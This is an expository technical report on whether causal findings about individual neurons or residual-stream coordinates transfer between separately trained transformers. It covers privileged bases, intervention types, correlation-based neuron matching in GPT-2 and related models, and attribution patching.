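# Can single neurons or coordinates carry causal findings from one neural network to another?

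## Neurons, coordinates and interventions in two separately trained models

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers often overwrite the activity of one part while the network runs and record how the output changes. Strictly, the result of such an intervention holds only for that network. If the same design is trained again on the same text with a different seed (the random number that sets the starting weights and often the order of the data), the second network will be about as capable as the first, but almost none of its internal numbers will match. A few neurons in the two networks do respond to the same inputs, but what an intervention reveals about one of them may not hold for its counterpart.

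Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if mechanisms recur across models, researchers could compile a reference table of them and consult it for each new model. If the details differ with every training run, it makes less sense to study any one network's details by hand.

### The residual stream and the MLP block

The networks here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. A final matrix, the unembedding, then converts the vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.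 A higher logit means a more probable token.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position by itself. If x is the residual vector after a normalization step, the block computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in and the bias b_in turn the 768 entries of x into 3,072 new numbers. The function σ then acts elementwise, meaning on each of those numbers separately. In GPT-2, σ is the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones nearly to zero. For example, it turns 2 into 1.95 and −2 into −0.05. W_out and b_out then convert the 3,072 results back into a vector of 768 entries, which is added to the residual stream.

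A neuron is one of the 3,072 hidden values after σ is applied. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate neuron j, and column j of W_out determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. Many newer models use a gated block, in which the hidden value is a product of two terms. For these models, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) treats the coordinate that enters the output matrix as the neuron.

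### Why the neuron axes matter and their numbering does not

Whether single hidden coordinates are meaningful depends on the network's activation function, σ. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) start with a network that has no activation function, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If its hidden values W₁x are multiplied by any rotation O, replacing W₂ with W₂O⁻¹ keeps the function the same, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. The choice of hidden coordinates in such a network is therefore arbitrary, since each one can be replaced by a mixture of the old ones without changing the outputs.

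When a layer applies an elementwise nonlinearity, later matrices cannot always undo a rotation of its neurons' values. One example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, 1) before ReLU for one input and (1, 2) for another. ReLU leaves both pairs unchanged, so the output matrix can give the two inputs different outputs. But if the plane is rotated by 90 degrees before ReLU, sending (a, b) to (−b, a), the pairs become (−1, 1) and (−2, 1). ReLU maps both to (0, 1), and no later matrix can recover the difference.

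Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out in general which matrices A can pass through σ, meaning that σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for some matrix B and every z. For the sigmoid function, only permutation matrices, which reorder the entries, qualify. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, give the same answer for GELU. With ReLU, a researcher can also double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the network's function. This doesn't work when σ is GELU because, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes, σ(αz) = ασ(z) then holds for every z only if α = 1.

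A basis is privileged if the architecture or the training process treats its axes differently from a random rotation of them. The neuron axes are the standard example. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. They transformed the values entering one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the rest for another 50 epochs. Random permutations with rescaling reduced accuracy much less than random rotations did. Brown and colleagues rotated and retrained one layer after another in a similar network, and the error rose about as much as when they filled the frozen layers with random weights.

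Reordering is harmless. Let P be a permutation matrix, and replace W_in with P W_in, b_in with P b_in and W_out with W_out Pᵀ. Because σ acts on each entry alone, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and PᵀP is the identity, so

W_out Pᵀ σ(P W_in x + P b_in) + b_out = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Swapping neurons 7 and 500 means swapping their rows in W_in, their entries in b_in and their columns in W_out. A layer of 3,072 neurons can be numbered in 3,072! ways without changing the function it computes. Neither random initialization nor training makes any numbering more likely than another, so there is no reason to expect neuron 500 in one model to correspond to neuron 500 in another, and researchers have to search for its counterpart. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early comparison of separately trained networks, did this by correlating the activations of units across networks, a measure that also ignores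 differences of scale.

The symmetry allows two networks to be reorderings of each other but does not guarantee it. In the image networks that Brown and colleagues compared, the average correlation after the best reordering stayed well below 1, and making the networks wider hardly improved it. In GPT-2-type models, only a few per cent of neurons have a close match. A privileged axis also need not carry a single meaning, since many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things).

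### Why the residual stream has no special axes by design

No elementwise function acts on the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another, so we can replace the stream vector x with Qx throughout, for any rotation Q, if we adjust the weights to match. For an MLP block, W_in becomes W_in Qᵀ, W_out becomes Q W_out, and b_out becomes Q b_out. Since W_in QᵀQ x = W_in x, the activation function σ receives the same values as before, and the block's output is rotated by Q before being added to Qx. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that σ never has to commute with Q, which is why the argument works for the residual stream but fails inside the hidden layer.

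In the normalization step, RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction along which all entries are equal. But Theus and colleagues show that one can move the subtraction and the learned scales into the neighbouring matrices, after which the stream can be rotated without changing the model's output. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested such a rotation on a trained transformer with an RMSNorm-style normalization. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The test loss of about 3.02 shifted by far less than it does between seeds.

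Residual coordinate 500 is therefore harder to match across networks than neuron 500. Renumbering may not produce a counterpart for it, because the second network can hold the same information along directions that don't line up with any single coordinate. Two recent single-author preprints report results of this kind. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compares nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and finds that their residual frames differ by what looks like a random rotation. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, finds that two GPT-2-sized models represent concepts in frames about 90 degrees apart, although the models agree on the directions that the unembedding reads. To align two separately trained GPT-2 models, Theus and colleagues accordingly look for a permutation of the neurons in each MLP layer, but for one rotation of the whole residual stream.

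Even where the architecture favors no particular axes, training can create special ones. In large transformers, a few residual stream coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the Adam optimizer.

### Four ways to intervene

An intervention overwrites a unit's activation, and the rest of the network then computes its output from the new value. The common kinds of intervention differ in the value that the researcher writes in. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". In a hypothetical model, m = 1 + 0.5a, where m is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris" and a is the activation of one neuron. On this prompt a is 4, so m is 3. The effect of an intervention is the drop in m.

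| Intervention | Value written in | m afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Mean ablation | 3, the neuron's average over many prompts | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Resampling | 3.6, its value on some other prompt | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Patching | 1, its value on "The Louvre is in" | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For one neuron and one prompt, the effect ranges from 0.2 to 2.0 depending on the intervention. Zero ablation is the easiest to carry out but the hardest to interpret because, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, an activation of zero has no special meaning. A neuron whose activation is usually near 3 supplies a constant that later layers may depend on, and removing it can disrupt the model's output even if the neuron has nothing to do with Rome. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the deviation from it.

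Resampling also preserves the usual level, and it replaces the activation with one that actually occurs. Over many draws it gives the average of the effects, whereas mean ablation gives the effect of the average activation, a difference that *The Hydra Effect* (2023) emphasizes. In the table's example the two methods would agree on average, because m is a linear function of a. But suppose a later component outputs a², and a is 0 on half of all prompts and 4 on the other half. Mean ablation sets a to 2, so the output is 4, while resampling gives 0 or 16, which average to 8.

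Patching is more pointed, because the researcher chooses the source prompt. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest; an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would change the language and keep the landmark. A neuron with the same value on both prompts shows no effect, however much the answer depends on it. (Usage varies: Heimersheim and Nanda also apply the name "resample ablation" to patching from an altered prompt into the original one, while Yavuz separates the two procedures as the table does.)

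Yavuz also gives a real example in which the finding depends on the choice of intervention. From Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, Yavuz selected twelve neurons for their zero-ablation effect on ten questions about capital cities. Zeroing all twelve cut the margin between the right and the wrong answer by 27 per cent, and the effect persisted when Yavuz rephrased the questions. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the twelve neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The answer depended on a steady signal from these neurons, and nothing suggested that the signal was specific to any one capital, such as Paris. Two separately trained networks could easily share neurons of this sort, and zeroing them in both networks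 would then produce matching effects that have nothing to do with the inputs to which the neurons respond.

### What would count as causal transfer

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in model A and its counterpart in model B, and measures what an intervention on A's neuron does. Causal transfer means that this measurement correctly predicts what the same intervention does in B. The weakest claim of transfer is that the counterpart also matters, so that ablating it disturbs B's output more than ablating random neurons does. A stronger claim is that the two neurons have the same kind of effect, such as making the model less likely to predict a year. The strongest is that the size of the effect in A on a given prompt predicts its size in B on that prompt.

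The weaker claims can hold even when the strongest, input-by-input prediction, fails. Suppose ablating a neuron in A lowers the logit of the right token by 2.0, 0.0, 1.0 and 0.2 on four prompts, and ablating a neuron in B lowers it by 0.2, 1.0, 0.0 and 2.0 on the same prompts. Both neurons matter, both push in the same direction, and the average effect is 0.8 in each model. But the correlation across prompts is −0.71, and using A's figures to predict B's would be less accurate than guessing 0.8 every time. Input-by-input prediction is the question here because only that would let a researcher skip the experiment on B.

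An experiment by McCann comes fairly close to testing whether findings about single neurons carry over between networks. McCann trained a tiny two-layer transformer on bracket sequences from five seeds, aligned the other copies with the first, and used effects computed in the first to predict the effects of intervening on the same components in the others. The correlations between predicted and measured effects were between 0.52 and 0.69, below the threshold of 0.99 that McCann had set beforehand. However, the components were large ones, such as attention heads. The correlations were also computed across components, so they show how well effects in one network predict which parts of another matter most, but not on which inputs those parts matter. Correlation also ignores scale. If every effect in another copy were half as large as in the first, the correlation would be perfect, but every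 prediction would be twice the measured effect.

In this literature, "transfer" can also mean that neurons chosen on one question have the same effect on other questions put to the same model. Yavuz tests this with two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching twelve neurons with their values from a simpler question, who the main character is, makes the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Across a set of such two-step questions, rephrasing hardly changed the ranking of effects among subsets of the twelve, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On their own question, the patched neurons typically removed all of the correct answer's margin over the simpler question's answer and left the model preferring the latter. On a different two-step question, the same neurons typically removed only 9 to 18 per cent of the margin.

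Those figures concern transfer between prompts. The study covers three families of models, but Yavuz selects neurons separately in each and does not match neurons across models, so the similar pattern in all three is a replication, not a transfer between models. Model Alignment Search, which *Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (2026) cites as a precedent, learns an invertible map between networks trained from different seeds and carries the value of a variable, such as a count, from one to the other.

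Only neurons whose ablation effects vary between prompts can be used to test input-by-input prediction across two models. If ablating a neuron had the same effect on every prompt, a single average would predict them all, and agreement between models A and B would not be evidence that the neurons respond to their inputs in the same way.

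## Finding the same neuron in another model by correlation

Gurnee and colleagues searched for a neuron's counterpart in another model by running separately trained copies of GPT-2 on the same text and checking which neurons became active in the same places. Most of what we know about matching neurons between language models trained from different seeds comes from their procedure.

### From activations to excess correlation

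Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Copies of the same size share their design and training text but differ in their seeds. They chose this case because a new seed is about the smallest change one can make to a model. If few neurons recur here, one would expect even fewer to recur between models that also differ in size or training data. The copies are labeled a to e, and the search starts from the neurons of copy a.

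Each copy reads the same 100 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of texts, in stretches of 512 tokens. Padding, line breaks and the marker at the start of each text don't count. Every neuron now has a list of 100 million activations. For neuron i in copy a and neuron j in another copy m, the Pearson correlation is

ρ(i, j) = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

where v_i is a neuron's activation, μ_i its mean and σ_i its standard deviation over all the tokens. Gurnee and colleagues computed this for every pair, including pairs from different layers. In GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, that means 98,304 × 98,304, or 9.7 billion, pairs for each of the four partner copies. Storing the activations of just two copies would take about 20 trillion numbers. Instead, the program keeps running sums of each neuron's activation, of its square and of the product for each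 pair, which is all the formula needs.

For each partner copy, they then kept only neuron i's highest correlation with any neuron in that copy. The neuron with that correlation is i's counterpart. But the best of 98,304 candidates may correlate fairly well with i even if no neuron in the partner does the same job. For example, if most activations in a layer rise and fall together, any neuron that follows the common trend will correlate with many others.

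To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the activations of each layer in the partner by a random Gaussian matrix, which in so many dimensions is close to a rotation. Every new coordinate is a random mixture of the layer's neurons. The rotated layer holds the same information as before, so the best correlation between i and any of its mixtures indicates how well i would match if the neuron axes had no special status. The excess correlation is what remains after subtracting this baseline and averaging over the partners:

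excess(i) = average over m of [max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_rot(i, j)]

Here ρ_rot is the correlation with the rotated coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "universal" if its excess correlation is above 0.5. Such a neuron is a recurring neuron in this report's terms.

Take one neuron as an example, with invented numbers throughout and four tokens instead of 100 million. Neuron i in copy a has the activations 0, 0, 4 and 0, and neuron j in copy b has 0, 2, 4 and 2. Their means are 1 and 2, so the deviations from the mean are (−1, −1, 3, −1) and (−2, 0, 2, 0). The products of these deviations add up to 8, and their squares add up to 12 and 8. The correlation is 8/√(12 × 8), or 0.82. If no other neuron in copy b does better, j is the counterpart. Suppose the same search in all four partners gives these values:

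| | b | c | d | e | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best correlation with any neuron | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Best correlation after rotation | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Difference | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The excess correlation is 0.60, so neuron i counts as recurring. If the rotated layers had given an average correlation of 0.35 instead of 0.20, the excess would have been 0.45 and neuron i would not have counted, even with the same counterparts.

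The requirement is looser than the word "universal" suggests. With a baseline of 0.20, a neuron meets it once its best correlations average 0.70. A linear prediction of one neuron's activation from its counterpart's would then explain about half of the variance (0.70² = 0.49). A neuron can even correlate at 0.70 with its counterparts in models b and c while those two counterparts are uncorrelated with each other. Anyone building a reference table of neurons that recur across many models would have to check the correlations between counterparts as well.

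Averaging could also hide a missing counterpart. For example, differences of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0 give an excess of 0.6, even though the last partner has no matching neuron. Such cases seem to be uncommon in GPT-2 medium, where a neuron with a close match in one copy usually has one in the others too. The gap between the highest and lowest of the four best correlations averages 0.105 for recurring neurons and 0.049 for all neurons.

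### How many neurons recur

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in copy a of GPT-2 medium, or 1.27 per cent, have an excess correlation above 0.5. (Gurnee and colleagues also print 1.23 per cent, which would be about 1,209 neurons, but the small difference matters little.) The share is 1.26 per cent for Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent for GPT-2 small.

For each layer of copy a, Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons' most highly correlated counterparts in the other copies were mostly in layers at a similar depth. The comparison covers all neurons, so even those without a close counterpart tend to resemble neurons at their own depth more than neurons elsewhere. For larger models, Gurnee and colleagues suggest searching only adjacent layers, which would take much less computation.

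By their own account, no principle singles out 0.5 as the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search with other values. They used the five copies of GPT-2 small at three points in training and 5 million tokens of text. The percentages of recurring neurons were as follows:

| Training steps | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
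| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

At 300,000 steps, lowering the cut-off for excess correlation from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the share of recurring neurons from 2.41 to 11.33 per cent, or from about 890 to about 4,180 of the model's 36,864 neurons. Tripling the length of training raises the share much less, from 4.74 to 5.71 per cent at a cut-off of 0.5. The excess correlations form a continuous range, with many neurons close to any cut-off, so no clear boundary separates recurring neurons from the rest. It is safer to say that close counterparts are rare in GPT-2 than to say that 1 or 5 per cent of neurons have one.

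The 5.71 per cent and the earlier 4.16 per cent are also calculated differently, so the later figure does not correct the earlier one. Nandan and colleagues apply the cut-off to each partner separately and average the resulting shares, whereas Gurnee and colleagues average the excess correlation over the four partners before applying the cut-off. Suppose a neuron's four differences are 0.55, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. Its mean of 0.475 falls below the cut-off of 0.5, but it passes with one partner out of four. Since more neurons lie just below 0.5 than just above it, counting partner by partner probably raises the share. The smaller sample also matters, because a neuron that fires on one token in a million fires about 100 times in the larger sample but only about five times in the smaller one, which is too few for a reliable correlation.

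Nandan and colleagues also used several checkpoints of each copy to test whether the same neurons stay above the cut-off as training continues. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that recur at one checkpoint still do so at the next. The figure is above 90 per cent in layers 10 and 11, near the end of the twelve-layer network, and lowest in roughly layers 2 to 5. It is slightly lower over the longer interval from 100,000 to 300,000 steps. Some of the apparent losses may be trivial, since a neuron whose correlation slips from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as lost. Other neurons begin to recur as training continues, but if at least 80 per cent of the first 4.74 per cent persist, these new ones make up at most about 3 in 10 of the recurring neurons at 200,000 steps. A neuron's match with its counterpart in another copy is therefore unlikely to be an accident of when training stopped.

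### Model size and the share of recurring neurons

GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small but fewer recurring ones, 1,253 against about 1,530, so its share of recurring neurons is less than a third as large. Gurnee and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggest that larger models may have fewer recurring neurons, which would fit an earlier finding by other researchers that fewer neurons in larger models have good descriptions in plain English.

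The study's third model suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, yet its share is almost the same as that of GPT-2 medium. GPT-2 small is therefore the outlier, and it also has more neurons with similar weights than the other two models. Pythia-160M differs from GPT-2 small in its training text, its treatment of word positions and its lack of dropout (randomly switching off activations during training), so the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

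The gap might also come from the measure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that excess correlation can fall with size if the best correlation with rotated neurons grows faster than the best correlation with real ones. With invented numbers, a neuron in a small model might reach 0.75 against a baseline of 0.20, an excess of 0.55, and a neuron in a larger model might reach 0.78 against 0.30, an excess of 0.48. The second neuron has the better counterpart, but its lower excess drops it from the count. Shi and colleagues observed a similar reversal in a measure that compares whole layers of language and vision models. In the LLaMA-1 family, similarity rose with model size (a trend of 0.68) but fell (−0.85) after they adjusted for chance agreement. They caution that this result still needs a confirmatory test, and they have not tested the explanation on neurons.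 Using one fixed baseline for all model sizes would be a simple check.

Training several large language models that differ only in their seeds is expensive, and Gurnee and colleagues stopped at a few hundred million parameters for that reason. For larger models, the best evidence comes from comparisons between different model families. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of models of similar size on about 10 million tokens of the Pile, lined up the tokens by their position in the text, and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each correlated most strongly with the other. They call these neurons Rosetta Neurons, after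 *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which found matching neurons in image classifiers and image generators of quite different designs.

The number of matches R follows a power law in the number of neurons N, R = cN^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. If N grows tenfold, R grows by a factor of 3 to 5, and the share of neurons with a match falls to between a third and a half of its former value. Over the whole range studied, from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the share falls to between 14 and 31 per cent of its initial value. Dravid and colleagues found a similar trend when they counted only neurons that recur in three families at once, and also in vision models with up to 5 billion parameters. Untrained networks gave very few matches, and their number did not rise with size, so having more candidates does not by itself explain the growth.

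Dravid and colleagues explain the law by competition for neurons. They assume that a model represents more features (properties of the input that help it to predict) than it has neurons. The most useful features each get a neuron mostly to themselves, and such a neuron is likely to appear in other models too. The remaining features share neurons in combinations that differ from model to model. A larger model can give more features their own neurons, but the number of features that share neurons grows faster than the number that have their own.

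The same law predicts a smaller gap between the two GPT-2 sizes than Gurnee and colleagues found. If 4.16 per cent of neurons recur in GPT-2 small, the law predicts between 2.5 and 3.1 per cent in GPT-2 medium. That would be a larger number of neurons than in GPT-2 small, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found a smaller one. However, the two studies count different things. The study behind the law counts neurons that are each other's best match, with no minimum correlation, and it compares models from different families, which differ in much more than their seeds. It therefore seems likely that the share of recurring neurons shrinks as models grow, but the sharp drop within GPT-2 probably has some further cause.

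### Earlier results from vision networks

Researchers first looked for matching neurons in image classifiers. *Convergent Learning* compared four networks trained from different seeds on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. All four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent accuracy. The paper compared each channel (a filter that the network applies at every position of an image) only with channels in the same layer of another network. The share of channels without any match above a correlation of 0.5 rose from 17 per cent in the first layer to 37, 63 and 92 per cent in the next three, then fell to 75 per cent in the fifth.

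These shares are not comparable with those for GPT-2, because the cut-off here applies to the plain correlation, with no baseline subtracted. Filters in the first layer work directly on the pixels, where there may be few useful things to detect, such as edges and patches of colour. By the fourth layer, the share of units with even a moderate counterpart had fallen below one in ten, although the networks were equally good at the task.

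*Convergent Learning* also compared two rules for choosing a counterpart. The first pairs each unit with its best match, even if that match is already paired with another unit, as in the later work on GPT-2. The second allows each unit only one partner and maximizes the sum of the correlations. The two rules mostly agreed for units with close matches. Where they differed, the one-to-one rule often gave much worse pairs. For instance, if one network had six units for faces and another had five, the sixth would be paired with an almost unrelated unit. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relations, left seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged, so the low numbers of matches are probably not due to the use of correlation.

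Brown and colleagues used the one-to-one rule on later vision networks and found that, for all but the narrowest, two trained networks had a lower average correlation than two untrained ones. Dravid and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they count the pairs that stand out, while Brown and colleagues average over all neurons in a layer. Training could lower the average match and still produce a small group of neurons with close counterparts, and the results for GPT-2 fit this explanation.

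Brown and colleagues also made neurons in two networks match better by copying the first few blocks of layers from a trained network into a second one, freezing them, and training the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the average correlation in the remaining layers considerably, in both a convolutional network and an image transformer. Evidently much of the mismatch in later layers stems from differences that arise in the early layers at the start of training. Researchers who want comparable neurons could use this method, but the two networks would no longer be independent, and their agreement would be little evidence about models that share no layers.

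### What the recurring neurons respond to

The recurring neurons in GPT-2 differ from the rest in ways that can be measured without comparing models. Gurnee and colleagues found that for most neurons, the input to the activation function has a roughly bell-shaped distribution over tokens. For recurring neurons, this input is usually negative and occasionally very large, so they are inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few.

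Skew and kurtosis both measure this. Skew is how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis is how much of its spread comes from extreme values. A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3, and the non-recurring neurons have about the same values. A hypothetical neuron that receives −2 on 99 per cent of tokens and 8 on the other 1 per cent would have a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. A neuron that detects a single, uncommon thing should have values like these. Recurring neurons also have unusually large weights and a large negative bias, which keeps them inactive by default. Since training penalizes large weights, a neuron that keeps them is probably useful, and ablations of recurring neurons support this.

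To find out what these neurons detect, Gurnee and colleagues first inspected many of them by hand and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test divides the tokens into two groups, such as those that contain a digit and those that don't. The score is the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that disappears once we know which group each token belongs to:

score = 1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | no) + β σ²(v | yes)] / σ²(v)

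where β is the fraction of tokens in the "yes" group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of tokens contain a digit, and that a neuron's activation averages 4 on those tokens and 0 on all others, with variances of 0.25 and 0.01. The overall variance is then 0.171, of which only 0.012 remains within the groups, and the score is 0.93. "Contains a digit" would be a good description of this neuron.

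Most of the recurring neurons that they could describe belong to a few families:

- Unigram neurons respond to one particular word or piece of a word. They are the most common family and sit mainly in the first two layers. Some of them also distinguish whether "on" is a word by itself, the start of a longer word or the middle of one.
- Alphabet neurons respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. GPT-2 medium has recurring neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.
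- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. They are most frequent in layers 4 to 6.
- Position neurons depend on how far into the text a token stands, whatever the token is, and are concentrated in layers 0 to 2.
- Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or particular verb forms, and occur at all depths.
- Semantic neurons respond to a topic or context, such as places in Canada, medical abstracts or text in languages other than English.

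Many of these properties are easy to identify from the text, and the first few families involve little more than a token's identity or position, so it is perhaps unsurprising that different copies of GPT-2 learn them. Semantic neurons are more interesting candidates for transfer, but they are the hardest to test for automatically, and Gurnee and colleagues expect that they missed many. The mix of families may be different in larger models. Dravid and colleagues find that as models grow, recurring neurons become more selective and more of them specialize in domains such as code and mathematics.

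One can also describe a neuron by its effect on the model's output. Multiplying its output weights by the unembedding matrix gives a rough estimate of how its activation changes each token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all recurring neurons in the later layers have a recognizable pattern of these effects. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, and partition neurons raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. Prediction neurons become common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons are more common in the last layers.

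This sequence is nearly the same in all five copies of GPT-2 medium, and similar in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. It describes all the neurons in a layer, including the great majority that have no close counterpart in another model. A researcher who examines a new copy of GPT-2 can therefore expect to find many suppression neurons near the end of the network, but can't expect any particular one to have a counterpart there.

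A neuron that recurs across models may still have several close matches in another model. Gurnee and colleagues found more near duplicates within a single model than they expected, including several neurons for the same word and 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. If three neurons in copy b correlate with neuron i at 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, the procedure picks the first, but it might pick the second on another sample of text. The counterpart is then better described as a small group of neurons than as the one the procedure picks.

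It is unclear why a model would use several neurons for one feature. Using more neurons may reduce the penalty on large weights, or some duplicates may be left over from earlier in training. Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons' weights and found very few literal duplicates, which they take as evidence for two other explanations. The neurons may form an ensemble, in which each makes its own errors and the average is more reliable than any one of them. Or they may respond alike to a common feature but also respond to different rarer features, in which case the choice between near duplicates could change what an intervention does.

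## Why neurons that fire together can act differently

The choice between near duplicates matters because correlation measures only how closely the neurons' firing matches. A neuron's effect on the output depends on its output weights and on how later layers process what it adds to the residual stream. Two neurons with a correlation of 1 can therefore have effects of different sizes or opposite signs. If the correlation is 0.95, there can also be inputs on which only one of the two neurons has any effect.

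### The first-order effect of an intervention

An MLP block adds a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + b_out to the residual stream, where a_i is the activation of neuron i and w_i is its column of W_out. If a researcher sets a_i to some value c, the residual vector changes by exactly (c − a_i)w_i. To get from there to an output score m, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", let g be the gradient of m at that point in the stream. Each entry of g is the rate at which m changes with the corresponding entry of the residual vector, once the later layers have recomputed. To first order, then,

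Δm ≈ (c − a_i)(w_i · g)

In the hypothetical Colosseum model, where m = 1 + 0.5a, the product w_i · g is 0.5. Zeroing an activation of 4 changes m by (0 − 4) × 0.5 = −2, the same drop as before.

Researchers call this estimate attribution patching. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) gives the same formula, the change in activation times the gradient of the score. According to *AtP* (2024), two forward passes and one backward pass yield an estimate for every component on a given pair of prompts, whereas exact measurement takes a separate run for each component. Yavuz used the estimate to shortlist neurons before intervening on them.

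The formula assumes that m changes linearly with the activation, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) attributes its error to the curvature of m between the activation's old and new values. Suppose a later component outputs the smaller of a and 1, and a is 4. A slight change in a has no effect, so the gradient and the estimate are both zero, but setting a to 0 lowers the component's output by 1. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error in GPT-2. The formula is a good guide to what an effect depends on, but researchers still need to measure the effect itself.

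### What correlation leaves open

For the counterpart j in model B, the estimate is (c − a_j)(w_j · g_B), where w_j and g_B are B's own output weights and gradient. A high correlation between the two neurons constrains only a_j, and it does not determine the scale or average of a_j, because correlation stays the same when we multiply one neuron's activations by a positive number or add a constant to them.

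The constant matters under zero ablation. Suppose i switches between 0 and 1 while j switches between 10 and 11 on the same tokens, each value half of the time, and w · g is 1 for both. Their correlation is 1, but zeroing i lowers m by 0 or 1, and zeroing j lowers it by 10 or 11. Mean ablation moves m by half a unit up or down in both models. (The steady signal from the Qwen3 neurons that Yavuz zeroed was a constant of this kind.)

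The gradient is a harder problem, because it changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose i and j are both 2 above their averages on two prompts, and w · g is 0.5 and then 0.1 in model A, but 0.1 and then 0.5 in model B. Mean ablation then lowers m by 1.0 and 0.2 in A and by 0.2 and 1.0 in B, so no rescaling of A's results would predict B's. Only normalization and the unembedding lie between a last-layer neuron and the logits, so for a fixed pair of tokens g varies mainly in length. Earlier neurons act through attention and MLP layers whose response depends on the rest of the text, so two models can differ more. Other things being equal, findings about late neurons should transfer more readily.

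The two residual streams use different coordinate frames, so comparing the output weights w_i and w_j directly would not show whether the neurons act the same way. The product w · g avoids this problem because a rotation Q of the stream rotates both vectors and leaves their product unchanged: (Qw) · (Qg) = w · g.

Training gives some reason to expect two neurons that fire on the same tokens to have similar effects. Gradient descent changes a neuron's output weights in proportion to its activation times the gradient of the loss, summed over tokens, so the same tokens update both neurons' output weights. But the gradient also depends on what the rest of the network already gets right. If other neurons in B already raise the logits of years after "born in" too far, training may make B's neuron lower those logits instead of raising them further.

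Gurnee and colleagues found some neurons in GPT-2 medium that raise the logits of years and others that lower them. The suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress. Prediction and suppression neurons for years should therefore tend to fire in the same places but push the logits in opposite directions. If a prediction neuron in one copy of the model correlated closely enough with a suppression neuron in another, a search by correlation would pair them.

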